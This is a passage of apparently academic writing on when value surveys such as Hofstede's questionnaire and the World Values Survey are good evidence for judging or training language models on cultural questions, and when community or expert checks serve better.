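Surveys have advantages that open methods rarely match. A good survey reports whom it reached, so critics can judge the sample. Hofstede's note, for example, gives enough detail to show that his original scores for the Arab countries came from only 141 IBM employees. Other researchers can also repeat the same question years later and count the answers without interpreting them, whereas results from free answers depend on who or what labels them. In earlier work, van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues call surveys a useful alternative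 where large-scale ethnography is lacking.

Open-ended questions can also be put to a carefully chosen sample, but these weren't. Nobody in the Nigerian sample was over 34, and more than half of the Americans were under 25.

Standard wording doesn't guarantee comparable answers either. The official page for Geert Hofstede's questionnaire, *VSM 2013*, says it publishes users' translations without quality control. Hofstede also insisted on matched samples, meaning samples alike in everything measurable except nationality, and fifty runs of one model don't meet that requirement when compared with IBM staff in 1970.

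Survey answers are necessary when the model's task is about public opinion. A ministry that uses a model to predict how people would react to a higher pension age has to check the predictions against survey answers, as does a researcher who tries out a questionnaire on simulated respondents. An auditor also needs survey answers to find out whose opinions a chatbot repeats by default, though Tao and colleagues caution against generalising from a model's survey answers to its wider use.

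Surveys may be less suitable for training. Kabir and colleagues suggest using survey data to teach models about cultural differences and point to a model that improved at tasks such as detecting offensive language. But Libovický cites later work in which training on the World Values Survey made a model's treatment of different cultures more uniform and damaged its factual knowledge.

Value surveys are the wrong evidence for many everyday uses of language models. Someone who asks how to address a Korean colleague's mother needs the right form of address, and Korean speakers can check whether the model gives it. A translator needs to know whether a phrase sounds rude. Developers of a recipe app can consult cooks. When a user wants advice about her own family, the model should be judged on whether it takes into account what she says about them.

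Some tasks need both kinds of evidence. A health service writing to older people about vaccination could use a survey to find out how many of them distrust doctors. It would also have to ask some of them why, and have someone from the same community read the letter before sending it.
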